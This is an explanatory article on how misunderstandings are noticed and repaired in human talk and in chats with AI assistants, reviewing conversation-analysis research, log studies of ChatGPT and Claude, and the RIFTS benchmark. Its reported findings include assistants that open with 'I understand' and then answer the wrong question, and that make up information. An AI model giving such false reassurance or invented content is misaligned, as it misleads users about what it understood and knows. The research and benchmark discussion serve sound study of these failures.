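# Teaching language models to notice and repair misunderstanding in conversation

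## How people notice and repair misunderstandings

When people talk, they keep checking whether they have understood one another, and when they have not, one of them usually tries to fix the problem. Researchers call this repair, a term that also covers fixing trouble in speaking and hearing. Sociologists and linguists had studied repair in recordings of ordinary talk for decades before anyone could hold a long conversation with a computer program. Many people now talk every day with AI assistants, which run on large language models (systems trained on very large collections of text to produce text), and misunderstandings arise in those conversations too.

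Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How do I get out of the lease without upsetting Sam?" The assistant drafts a polite letter giving notice to Sam, whom it takes to be the landlord. The user writes back, "No, I mean my flatmate. Sam's staying on." The assistant's mistake is a misreading, because it took the message in a sense the user did not intend. If the assistant had understood that Sam was the flatmate but got the notice period wrong, it would have made a factual error instead.

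The word "Sam" is the trouble source, the word, phrase or turn that the repair addresses. (A turn is one party's talk before the other's begins.) The question was also an underspecified request, because it left out information the assistant needed to tell which answer the user wanted. The assistant could have obtained that information with a clarification request, such as "Who's Sam?" The trouble arose from a lack of common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. The user knew who Sam was and wrote as though the assistant did too.

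### The parts of a repair

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gives the standard account, based on tapes and transcripts of naturally occurring conversations. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because much of what they found involved no mistake. A speaker searching for a name is doing repair, although there is no error to replace, and many audible errors are never repaired. They concluded that anything a speaker says can become a trouble source.

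They also separated initiating a repair, which signals that there is trouble, from completing it. The outcome is usually a quick solution, though some attempts fail, as when a speaker answers "Hm?" with "Forget it." Either the person who produced the trouble source or the other party can initiate the repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations.

| Who initiates | Who completes | In the recordings | In a conversation about the lease |
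|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker changes "this year" to "I mean this quarter" | The user adds "my flatmate, I mean" before sending |
| Other party | Speaker | Dan confirms that Al is here, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan amends it to "Well he was" | The assistant asks who Sam is and the user explains |
| Speaker | Other party | A speaker cannot recall Watts's first name and a listener supplies "Dan" | The user cannot think of the word "sublet" and the assistant supplies it |
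| Other party | Other party | A listener replaces "playing around" with "fooling around" | The assistant points out that the agreement is a licence and not a lease |

Speakers fix their own talk far more often than others fix it for them. Schegloff and colleagues give no counts. They consider the imbalance obvious from even casual inspection and focus on explaining what produces it.

Part of the explanation is that the speaker gets the first two chances to make a repair, one during the turn and one just after it. The listener gets the next chance, and if they let it pass, the speaker gets another in the third turn. Listeners seldom interrupt to start a repair, and they often pause first, which gives the speaker extra time. In one recording of children playing tag, a boy counting to ten jumps from six to eleven, then continues with eight, nine and ten. The girl listening evidently knows what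 is wrong, but waits until he finishes counting before asking "Eleven?"

Listeners who notice a problem usually point it out and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they could fix it themselves. For example, when a man mentions a "waiter" and his listener replies "Wait-er?", he corrects himself with "Waitress, sorry." Speakers therefore usually make the correction themselves, whether they or their listeners notice the problem first. The technical term for this pattern is a "preference" for self-correction, which refers to how talk is organised rather than to what the participants want.

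Schegloff and colleagues reason that people rarely correct each other because anyone who has understood a turn well enough to correct it has also understood it well enough to answer it, and so ordinarily answers it. When people do correct others, they tend to hedge ("Quail, I think") or make the correction a joke, and the person corrected often hears it as disagreement. Correction by others seems less rare in talk with children, and perhaps with learners of any age, though the researchers offer this exception with some reservation because they had little data on it.

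The arrangement suits the lease example because only the user knows which Sam the question was about. If the assistant had asked, the user could have told it.

### From "huh?" to "you mean...?"

Schegloff and colleagues rank clarification requests by how well they show the speaker where the trouble is. The weakest are "Huh?" and "What?", then question words such as "who" and "where", then a partial repeat with a question word ("All the what?"), then a partial repeat alone ("One ten?"). The strongest is "you mean" followed by a possible understanding. In response to the question about the lease, an assistant could work its way up from "Sorry?" through "Who?", "Upsetting who?" and "Sam?" to "You mean your landlord?"

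Speakers act on this ranking. They break off a weaker form halfway to substitute a stronger one, and when one request fails they try a stronger one. In one of the recordings, a speaker mentions a cousin who teaches somewhere. The listener asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess is wrong, but it still clears things up, because in rejecting it the speaker adds that the cousin's workplace is a big university in Columbia, and the listener replies "Oh in Columbia." When a guess is phrased as a question, the other person can easily reject it. The assistant in the lease example also guessed, but it wrote a whole letter based on its guess before the user could correct it.

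All of that evidence was in English. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, looked for the same patterns in twelve languages from eight language families on five continents, including Mandarin, Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends in informal conversation, often while eating, cooking or playing games, and coded each case in which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes. Not counting repeated attempts to resolve the same problem, 95% of cases came within 4.13 minutes of the previous one.

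Three formats made up 92% of cases on average. Dingemanse and colleagues call them the open request ("Huh?"), the restricted request ("Who?") and the restricted offer, which puts forward a candidate for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). Every language had all three, and people in every language chose among them in much the same way, using the most specific one they could. The researchers estimated a 39% chance of an open request in ordinary conditions. This rose to 78% when there was noise during the troublesome turn, and to 76% when talk overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. After an open request failed, the next attempt had only about a 17% chance of also being open.

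A specific question takes more effort to produce than an open one. Offers averaged 13 written characters, while open requests averaged 3.7. But "huh?" obliges the speaker to say the whole thing again, while an offer may need only a "yeah" in reply, so whoever makes the offer takes on work the speaker would otherwise have to do. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the turn they repaired, so checking takes fairly little effort.

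The 1.4-minute figure counts only trouble that a listener noticed and raised. It leaves out corrections that speakers made after seeing a wrong reply, as well as misunderstandings that nobody noticed. It also describes relaxed talk among people who know each other well, so it may not apply to other settings.

### When the reply gives the misreading away

A listener cannot ask about a problem they have not noticed. In the lease example, the assistant's reading of "Sam" made sense, so it had no reason to ask a question. The misreading became clear only from the letter.

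Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, bases a general account of repair on the fact that most turns respond to the one before and so show how their speaker understood it. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows, without trying to, that they heard a question, thought the other person had finished, and thought a short answer was appropriate. The first speaker can check this and object if any of it is wrong.

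One of Schegloff's cases comes from a Civil Defense headquarters, where Annie, the press relations officer, asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. Her question is in first position. Zebrach replies "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. His reply, in second position, would be a good answer to a question about shelters, but Annie was asking about roads, and she can now see that he misunderstood. In third position, she tells him she does not mean the shelters and says, "I mean on the roads." Zebrach says "Oh!", falls silent for eight seconds, checks that she wants the closed roads, and begins a new list with Broadway.

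Annie's correction is a third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding of their own earlier turn after the other person's reply has revealed it. According to Schegloff, the main function of such a repair is to let the other person respond to the first turn again. Zebrach replaces the list of shelters with a list of roads. Similarly, when the user writes "No, I mean my flatmate", the original question needs a different answer, and adding a note of apology to the end of the landlord letter is not enough.

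Third-position repairs have four components, nearly always in the same order, though speakers often leave some out. The first is a particle, usually "no". The second accepts the other person's reply, and appears mostly when that reply was an apology or an excuse ("No, that's okay"). The third rejects the wrong understanding ("I don't mean the landlord"). The fourth is the repair proper, which typically follows "I mean" and may contrast the two meanings, reword the original, give specifics or explain. Schegloff stresses that the opening "no" does not express disagreement, since speakers go on to repair their own earlier words, not the other person's.

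People may misunderstand what someone was referring to, as with Sam and the roads, or what they were doing by speaking. In a group therapy session, the therapist remarks that Al tends to pull one or two others onto his side. Roger takes this as an attack on a friend and answers "Well so do I", and the therapist has to say "I'm not criticizing."

Most of these repairs come in the turn right after the mistaken reply, but that reply can come long after the misunderstood remark. A teenager phoning a radio programme says that suburban delinquents do not usually rob for the sake of the object. A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentions "the kid who robs a store". The caller learns only then that the host had serious crime in mind, and explains that the remark was about school vandalism.

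Sometimes the person who misunderstood notices the mistake before the other speaker corrects it. In one example, a civil defence director telephones a truck-yard manager named Phil, but the manager's son, also named Phil, answers. The director greets him and asks about requests for trucks, and the son replies, "Oh you want my daddy." He had thought the greeting was meant for him until he heard the question. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. An assistant would do the same if the user ignored the landlord letter and asked whether Sam could find someone for the spare room, and the assistant realized from this that Sam was the flatmate. Schegloff had only a handful of examples and advises caution about them, but this kind of repair matters for assistants because it doesn't require the user to explain the mistake.

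Two similar cases differ from third-position repair. If the assistant had merely answered "Okay" and the user had then added that Sam was a flatmate, the user would have been amending a turn that nobody had visibly misunderstood. *Third turn repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) reserves the term "third-turn repair" for such cases. Work on language models draws the boundary more loosely. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) counts a user's "Are you sure?" as initiating third-position repair. It doesn't meet Schegloff's definition, because the user is doubting the model's answer, not clarifying their own earlier words.

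### Misunderstandings that people miss

People do not notice every misunderstanding, so human conversation is an imperfect standard of vigilance. Third-position repair works only if the misunderstood speaker can tell that the reply rests on a misunderstanding and which one it is. Schegloff finds it striking how regularly people manage this, but he also gives cases where they do not.

In one exchange, a man with a suspended driving licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host assumes that he is an instructor and asks what he does at the school now that he cannot drive. The caller does not see the point of the question, so he says "Excuse me?", hears it again, and asks what the host means. A few turns later, he mentions that he is not an instructor yet. A third-position repair would have settled the misunderstanding at once, but he did not know that the host had misunderstood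 what he said earlier.

The other misunderstanding escalated much further. During the Vietnam War, a host and a caller were discussing American withdrawal, and the host made a comparison with the Korean War. They then discussed why the United States was "there". The caller, who meant Korea, said it was because of the United Nations. The host, who meant Vietnam, called this a "cockeyed idea". By the end they were close to shouting, each convinced that the other was ill-informed or ill-tempered. Two ordinary callers might not have spoken again after that, but this caller later rang back with a page reference from the *World Almanac*, and they discovered that they had been arguing about different countries.

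People also notice misunderstandings without correcting them. In a telephone call between two sisters, Betty asks whether Ann's husband had gone fishing or golfing, and Ann answers as though the question were about herself. Betty sympathises, then a moment later asks about the husband again as if for the first time. The lack of a correction is therefore weak evidence that a reply was right, both for an analyst and for an assistant whose user has moved on.

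None of this shows how often people miss misunderstandings. Analysts mainly find the ones that something later reveals, as the second phone call did, because the others leave little evidence in a recording.

### Understanding well enough

If checking is imperfect and takes effort, people need a way to decide how much checking to do. The psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, propose that for each utterance the parties try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood it "well enough for current purposes". Grounding is the joint process of reaching that belief. On this view, saying something is not enough to add it to common ground. Petukhova and Bunt summarise the model in two phases: the speaker presents an utterance for the listener to consider, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it.

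Kruijff-Korbayová (2008), in a set of lecture slides titled *Grounding*, lists five forms of that evidence from Clark and Schaefer's work: repeating the words, demonstrating an understanding of them, acknowledging them, making a relevant next contribution, and simply continuing to pay attention. Some are more informative than others. If the assistant had only said "Got it", the user could not have known that it had the wrong Sam, whereas "So Sam is your landlord" would have exposed the mistake. Observable moves that help establish mutual understanding, such as acknowledgments, clarifications, follow-up questions and repairs, are called grounding acts. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum built a model around these acts and examined how well it and Clark and Schaefer's model would work in systems that collaborate with people.

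How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on what the parties are doing. If the assistant is only drafting a letter and guesses wrong about Sam, the user can delete the draft. If it can also send email, the landlord may receive notice that the user never meant to give, so a short question beforehand seems worthwhile.

How people notice and repair misunderstandings also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, observe that grounding differs between face-to-face conversation and personal letters because each medium offers different techniques for checking understanding, and these take different amounts of effort. A listener across a table can frown halfway through a sentence, but someone writing an email or letter gets no such signal. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people respond by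 grounding larger instalments at a time.

In a typed chat with an assistant, replies arrive in seconds and the whole exchange stays on the screen for rereading, which should make repair easy. But the user usually sends a complete message and gets a complete answer, with no frown or hesitation along the way to signal a misunderstanding. The assistant can therefore misread a name and write several paragraphs based on that mistake before the user can object.

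Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that every step away from face-to-face talk removes resources that repair depends on, and that AI systems add a link that cannot notice its own misreadings. Decades of research support the first claim, but the second is too strong as a general statement, since a model that responds with "Who's Sam?" has caught a possible misreading before making it. Abbaschian also cites earlier research in which people were less likely to initiate repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. If that holds for today's assistants, the model has to do more of the checking.

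### How a chat model is made

Whether a model does any of that checking depends largely on its training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and from this it acquires most of its command of language and its general knowledge. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer people. Instruction tuning trains it further on example conversations in which requests get suitable replies. In preference optimisation, people or a scoring model compare or rate alternative replies, and developers adjust the network to make it more likely to produce the kind that scores well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward may come from the same sort of scoring model, so the two stages overlap, or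 from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. After training, the network's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so when a user writes "No, I mean my flatmate", the model has to work out what went wrong from the text of the conversation.

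## Who does the repairing when people talk to AI assistants

In the lease example, the assistant guessed and the user had to correct it. This seems to be the usual pattern in logs of real conversations. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) classified what users and assistants did, turn by turn, in tens of thousands of chats with OpenAI's models. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined where 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, ran into difficulty and what users did about it.

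Users' repairs can be very short. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples from students' chats with ChatGPT, including "no i mean without using boolean" and "no i mean about me." These repairs have the form that Schegloff found in recorded talk.

### Sorting turns into acts

Building on Clark and Schaefer and later work, Shaikh and colleagues divided grounding acts into three groups meant to fit both users and assistants. Advancing acts signal that understanding is going well, disambiguating acts are meant to reduce doubt about what someone meant, and addressing acts respond to a failure.

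| Group | Act | In a conversation about the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn: the expected response | The assistant drafts the letter |
| Advancing | Acknowledgment | "I see, you'd like to leave on good terms" |
| Advancing | Follow-up: a request that builds on the last turn | "Can you make it shorter?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Who's Sam?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response: more than the other party reasonably asked for | The assistant adds a guide to tenancy law |
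| Addressing | Repair | "No, I mean my flatmate" |
| Addressing | Reformulation: the same request in other words | "How can I move out and stay friends with Sam?" |
| Addressing | Restart | The user opens a new chat and tries again |

Over-response counts as a disambiguating act because an assistant that covers several possible wishes at once is less likely to miss the right one, though the user has more to read. Repair is a broader category here than Schegloff's third-position repair. For example, it includes a user who receives too much text and writes "Just give me the story, nothing else." That user is objecting to the amount of text, and the model may have interpreted the request correctly.

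The conversations, all in English, came from three collections. WildChat holds chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers took one conversation per user from it, 55,344 in all. Another 13,100 came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI's models. For comparison, the researchers used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

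GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the messages. Three of the researchers checked its work by labelling 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. After they discussed their disagreements and relabelled, their average agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against their final labels, the model scored 0.75 out of 1 on macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights every category equally. That is reasonable for this kind of task, but the hand-labelled set contained only ten repairs and seven clarifications, so gaps of a point or two between the rarer acts mean little.

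### How often each side acts

| Act | Users, with an AI assistant | AI assistants | Users, with a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 18% of turns | not given | 3% | not given |
| Reformulation | 5% | not given | 4% | not given |
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Over-response | 0% | 45% | not given | 5% |

Users repaired misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with an AI assistant and 3% of their turns with a human one. The 18% is in some doubt because Shaikh and colleagues also write that restarts, which made up 10.7% of sessions among WildChat's repeat users, were more common than repair. They may have swapped the figures for repair and reformulation in one place, or counted repair differently in the other. Either way, users repaired or reformulated more often with AI, doing one or the other in 23% of their turns, compared with 7% with a person.

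In this count, a restart is a session that the user opens by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Some of these users may have wanted a second version of a good answer, but many had presumably decided that starting over was easier than explaining.

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that users asked for clarification three times as often as the models did (6% of turns against 2%). The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ are a more natural comparison, and they also asked in only 2% of their turns. The models' users did far more repair, but the figures do not show that the models asked less than a human assistant would. Perhaps the MultiWOZ requests were clear enough that assistants rarely needed to ask, while many WildChat requests were not. The researchers warn that differences in the tasks make direct comparison difficult. A cleaner test would be to give the WildChat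 requests to human assistants and count their questions.

The models do look different from people on follow-ups. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. In an earlier experiment, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) linked models' shortage of grounding acts to training on preference data. The models did produce plenty of acknowledgments, but a reply that opens with "I understand" and then answers the wrong question is worse than one with no acknowledgment, because it falsely reassures the user.

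Instead of asking, the models mostly wrote more. They over-responded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Newer models still have trouble correcting this. *UXBench Pro* (2026) measures how often assistants can repair real failures, with an automated judge deciding whether the new response is satisfactory. The success rate was 53.1% for mismatches with the user's intent, but only 32.8% for excessive length. Stronger models did better on every type of failure.

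### Why trouble clusters

In these conversations, trouble is more likely right after earlier trouble. In WildChat, the probability that a user's first turn contained an addressing act was 0.12. After one such turn, the probability that the next would contain another was 0.30. In Bing Chat, the probability rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Smooth conversations also tended to stay smooth. The probability of an advancing act rose from 0.32 to 0.47 in WildChat and from 0.23 to 0.44 in Bing Chat when the previous turn had contained one.

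The data from Shaikh and colleagues do not show whether one misunderstanding causes the next or whether some conversations are just harder than others. Sometimes one surely does cause the next, as when a model keeps building on a wrong guess. But differences in difficulty alone could produce the same numbers. Suppose that four in five conversations are easy, with a 5% chance of trouble at each turn, and the rest are hard, with a 40% chance. The overall rate is then 12%. But a turn with trouble probably comes from a hard conversation, so the chance of trouble at the next turn is about 28%, close to what Shaikh and colleagues observed. Either way, an assistant that has just been corrected has good reason to check more carefully than it did before.

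### Predicting trouble from the request

If some requests are likely to cause trouble whatever the assistant replies, a system might spot them in advance. To test this, Shaikh and colleagues built a forecaster by further training Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on WildChat transcripts. After each user message, they added a marker for the kind of act that the user's next message contained. In the lease example, the marker after the original question would be "addressing", because the user's next message was a repair.

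The model learned to predict these markers along with the rest of the text, and errors on the markers counted double in training. To make a forecast, the researchers gave it a user's message and read off the probability it assigned to each marker. The model isn't given the assistant's reply, so its forecast has to account for any reply the assistant might plausibly write.

It did this slightly better than chance, with an average ROC AUC of 0.61. This means that, given one request that led to a certain kind of act and one that did not, it ranked the first higher 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini, given only a few examples, scored 0.51. So the wording of a request helps only slightly in predicting trouble, as with the lease question, which looks ordinary until the letter arrives.

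### The RIFTS benchmark

The forecaster was more useful for picking out extreme cases. Shaikh and colleagues used it to build RIFTS, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They chose requests whose outcome the forecaster had predicted correctly and with the highest confidence. The tasks fall into four categories of roughly equal size, and a model earns a point by responding with the right kind of act.

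| What the forecaster expects of the user | Example request | Response that earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing a failure | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarification request |
| Disambiguating | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarification request |
| Advancing | A request to name a technical blog | A follow-up question |
| None of these | A request to convert one data type to another in the Rust programming language | Neither |

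The seven models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three kinds of response. They scored 96% on requests that needed no question and about 2% on the others. They did worse than chance because they almost never asked anything. A model that never asked would score 24%, since 139 of the 578 tasks in the test set need no question.

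Shaikh and colleagues then tried a fix they call "dumb by design". When the forecaster predicted trouble or doubt, they added an instruction to ask for clarification. When it predicted that the user would want to build on the answer, they added an instruction to answer and then ask a follow-up question. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B went from the bottom group to 54%, about double the best score without it. The model could evidently already ask questions but needed a prompt to do so.

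The 54% probably overstates how well the method works. One forecaster selected the test requests it could classify most easily, and a similar forecaster then decided when to add the instruction. The researchers trained the two on separate data, which prevents outright leakage, but both had learned similar patterns. On ordinary requests, where the forecaster is only a little better than chance, it would often prompt for a question at the wrong moment.

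The scoring also assumes that a clarifying question is the right response to requests like those that tended to cause users trouble with OpenAI's models of the time. Nobody checked that a question would have served those users better. Asking seems clearly right for "I need to remove a heart", which could concern surgery, a drawing or a social media post. For tailbone pain, many people would rather have a list of common causes, followed by a question if needed.

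### Do newer models ask more?

The published RIFTS scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current assistants. In a later paper, *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) had five small models each produce ten answers to a RIFTS request and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. All five models gave more varied answers to the ambiguous requests than to the clear ones. Variation in a model's answers is therefore some evidence that a request is ambiguous, even when any single answer reads as confident.

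More capable models do not necessarily ask more questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models simulated requests with crucial information missing, and scored whether they asked for it. A model lost four of its ten points if its questions missed the most important gap. Asking was one of six behaviours tested, all related to leaving users in control. Results varied substantially between developers, and more capable models did not consistently show more of these behaviours. Every request in the asking test calls for a question, so a model that asked indiscriminately would score well, whereas RIFTS would penalise it for asking about clear requests. Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that experienced users may leave details out on purpose and prefer an immediate best guess.

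Newer models differ considerably in how often they ask questions when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 52% of sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Claude never asked more than once in a session, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.71 questions in the sessions where it asked. These figures aren't comparable to the 2% from the logs, which is a share of turns in everyday chat. Still, they mean we can't safely assume that today's assistants ask as rarely as those of 2024.

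### Friction in conversations with Claude

The study by Shao and colleagues is much more recent and covers conversations on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. It excludes Anthropic's agent products. The researchers, based at Stanford, wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic ran a tool called Clio, in which a model answers the questions for each conversation and then groups similar answers into clusters. The researchers received the clusters, with their sizes, descriptions and overlaps, but never saw the conversations.

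One question was whether the conversation contained "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", and the answer was yes for 49.7% of conversations. This covers far more than misreading, since the question lists incorrect outputs, unmet expectations and failed attempts as well as misunderstandings. For example, it counts as friction when Claude cannot open a user's link, even if both sides understand the request. Research on conversation between people has used "friction" more narrowly. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), a study of people solving technical problems by text chat, it means a disruption in the flow of talk, which often came from the participants' differing beliefs and assumptions.

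For each case of friction, the labelling model also named the main source.

| Main source of friction | Share of friction cases |
|---|---|
| Both sides: an underspecified request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% |
| The model: mostly limits on what it could do (28.5%) or made-up information (8.3%) | 38.6% |
| The user: almost always an underspecified request (18.8%) | 19.4% |

The 42.0% figure comes closest to measuring misreading, and equals about 21% of all conversations. If it is roughly right, a vague request followed by a wrong guess is the most common way conversations with Claude run into difficulty. Including the cases blamed on the user alone, underspecified requests played a part in about 61% of friction. Assigning blame is partly a matter of interpretation, because the labelling model could blame the lease question on the user for leaving out who Sam was, or on both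 sides since the assistant guessed without asking.

Shao and colleagues call friction productive when it leads to clarification, learning or a better result. In one of their examples, taken from WildChat, the assistant answers wrongly because of an ambiguous abbreviation, and the user explains it and gets a usable rewrite. In an example of unproductive friction, the user challenges the assistant's guess about a synthesizer, and the assistant admits that it is unsure but offers no evidence and does not settle the question.

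### Which recovery strategies work

Users took active steps to deal with friction in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. Shao and colleagues sorted these steps using the categories from *Navigating Rifts*. Repair was the most common, at 49.7% of friction cases (coincidentally the same as the overall friction rate), followed by reformulation at 22.3%. The definition of repair is again broad, covering both pasting in text that Claude could not open and saying "no, I meant the other one".

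Disambiguating acts, such as asking Claude a clarifying question, led to a productive outcome 67.1% of the time, and repairs did so 61.8% of the time. Some narrower strategies were productive more often, such as challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%), asking for a simpler output (80.3%), and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording the request did worse, and was unproductive in 19.8% of cases overall and 40.4% when the user reworded after removing an image.

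A plausible reason for this pattern is that a user who writes "I don't mean the landlord" tells the model which part of its understanding to discard, while rewording the original question leaves the model to work out what was wrong, and it may make the same mistake again. But users did not choose their strategies at random. Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, and someone who keeps rewording a request may be asking for something the model cannot do. So these rates are weak evidence that a given user would succeed more often by switching strategies.

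The labels are the study's weakest point. For each question, the researchers compared a Claude model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until agreement reached 100% on the same ten conversations. That is little evidence of how the model would do on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten fresh conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of around 70%. The researchers also ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but checked only whether the answers were suitably varied. They could see the Claude conversations only as clusters, so they couldn't check any of those labels. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment* gives a specific reason for concern, since the language models it tested could identify obvious friction but struggled with subtle cases.

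### Reading the two studies together

The two studies used different methods and looked at different companies' assistants, but both found that users do a lot of repair. Both also suggest that trouble arises when a request leaves something out and the model answers anyway. Shaikh and colleagues found that models almost never asked about vague requests, and the largest category of friction that Shao and colleagues found was of this kind.

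The 18% and 49.7% figures don't show that things have got worse, because the first is a share of user turns and the second is a share of whole conversations, and a long conversation has more chances to go wrong. If trouble occurred independently in 12% of user turns, about 47% of conversations with five user turns would contain some. The two figures could therefore reflect much the same amount of trouble. Friction is also the broader category, and the users, tasks and labelling models all differed.

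The measured rate of restarts depends heavily on how they are defined. Restarts made up 10.7% of sessions in WildChat, where Shaikh and colleagues counted people who came back with the same request in a new session. They made up only 0.8% of friction cases on Claude.ai, where Shao and colleagues could count only people who started again within the same chat, and acknowledge that their figure may be too low. Neither study counts users who closed the window and tried elsewhere as restarts, and neither can reliably count failures that users never mention.

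Shao and colleagues also did not compare Claude with human assistants or measure how often Claude asked for clarification. They count "clarification loops" as friction, so an assistant that asked more questions could score higher on friction even if it misread fewer requests.

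## Why trained models guess and then keep to the guess

In the lease example, the assistant could write to the landlord without asking who Sam is, then keep treating Sam as the landlord while the user mentions things that only fit a flatmate. Researchers usually blame the failure to ask on training that rewards complete answers. They disagree about why models fail to recover. Some blame the models' reliance on their own earlier replies, and others blame users who are unclear and never object.

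### Comparing a model's next turn with a person's

The training explanation goes back to *Grounding Gaps*, in which Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues compared people's replies in conversations with replies a model wrote in their place. They used 100 conversations each from emotional support chats, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the model was given the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote its own reply. Because the person and the model were answering the same messages, different tasks cannot explain differences between their replies, as they can in chat logs.

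GPT-4 then labelled the turns as clarification requests, follow-up questions, acknowledgments or none of these. GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. (Averaging the nine published comparisons gives about 73%.) The gap varied a lot. In the emotional support chats, none of GPT-3.5's turns contained a clarification request, compared with 3.05% of people's turns, but in the lessons its turns contained follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers' did. Part of the gap comes from a strict definition of acknowledgment. A turn counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so one that began "I understand" and went straight on to advice was excluded.

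The researchers also checked whether the model used these acts at the same points as people. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.11 for both follow-ups and acknowledgments and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. When counsellors wrote the next turn for a sample of the emotional support chats, their agreement with each other was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, although the last figure is based on only four clarifications.

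Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not fix this. Its follow-ups in the support chats rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. Its clarifications rose from none to about 1%, but these matched human clarifications no better than chance.

### What preference optimisation changed

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it on the emotional support chats as training went on. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement with people. During preference optimisation, agreement fell for all three acts, and its correlations with the amount of training ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. They concluded that preference optimisation erodes grounding and makes grounding acts rarer, but their figures for Mistral support only part of that conclusion.

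| Act | Human supporters | Mistral after instruction tuning | Mistral after preference optimisation | Agreement with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.87% of turns | 20.03% | 15.99% | 0.18, then 0.15 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.89% | 12.08% | 19.11% | 0.27, then 0.19 |
| Clarification | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% | 0.12, then 0.10 |

Only follow-ups became rarer. Acknowledgments rose by more than half and clarifications doubled, so the three acts together went from about 33% of turns to 36%. The doubling means little, since clarifications rose only from roughly five turns to ten out of 1,100. The fall in agreement is also uncertain. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers began preference optimisation from whichever of ten saved versions agreed best with people, so chance probably raised that version's score a little.

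A second test gives better evidence about placement. It used versions of Llama 7B that another group had trained on human feedback with two methods of preference optimisation. With both methods, agreement fell by about a third for follow-ups and acknowledgments and by more than half for clarifications. The frequency of clarification barely changed, from 2.24% of turns to 2.11% with one method and 2.58% with the other. Before any instruction tuning, Llama had asked for clarification in 3.01% of turns, almost exactly the human rate.

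The better-supported finding from these experiments is that preference optimisation made models worse at choosing when to use grounding acts. The experiments do not show that it stopped models from asking for clarification, because Mistral almost never asked even before that stage, and Llama's rate of asking fell more during instruction tuning.

### Why raters prefer an answer

There is still a good argument that rating single replies discourages models from asking questions. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the lease question. One asks "Who's Sam?" and the other is a polite letter to the landlord. The rater did not write the lease question and does not know who Sam is either. If Sam seems most likely to be the landlord, the letter looks helpful and asking who Sam is looks like a delay.

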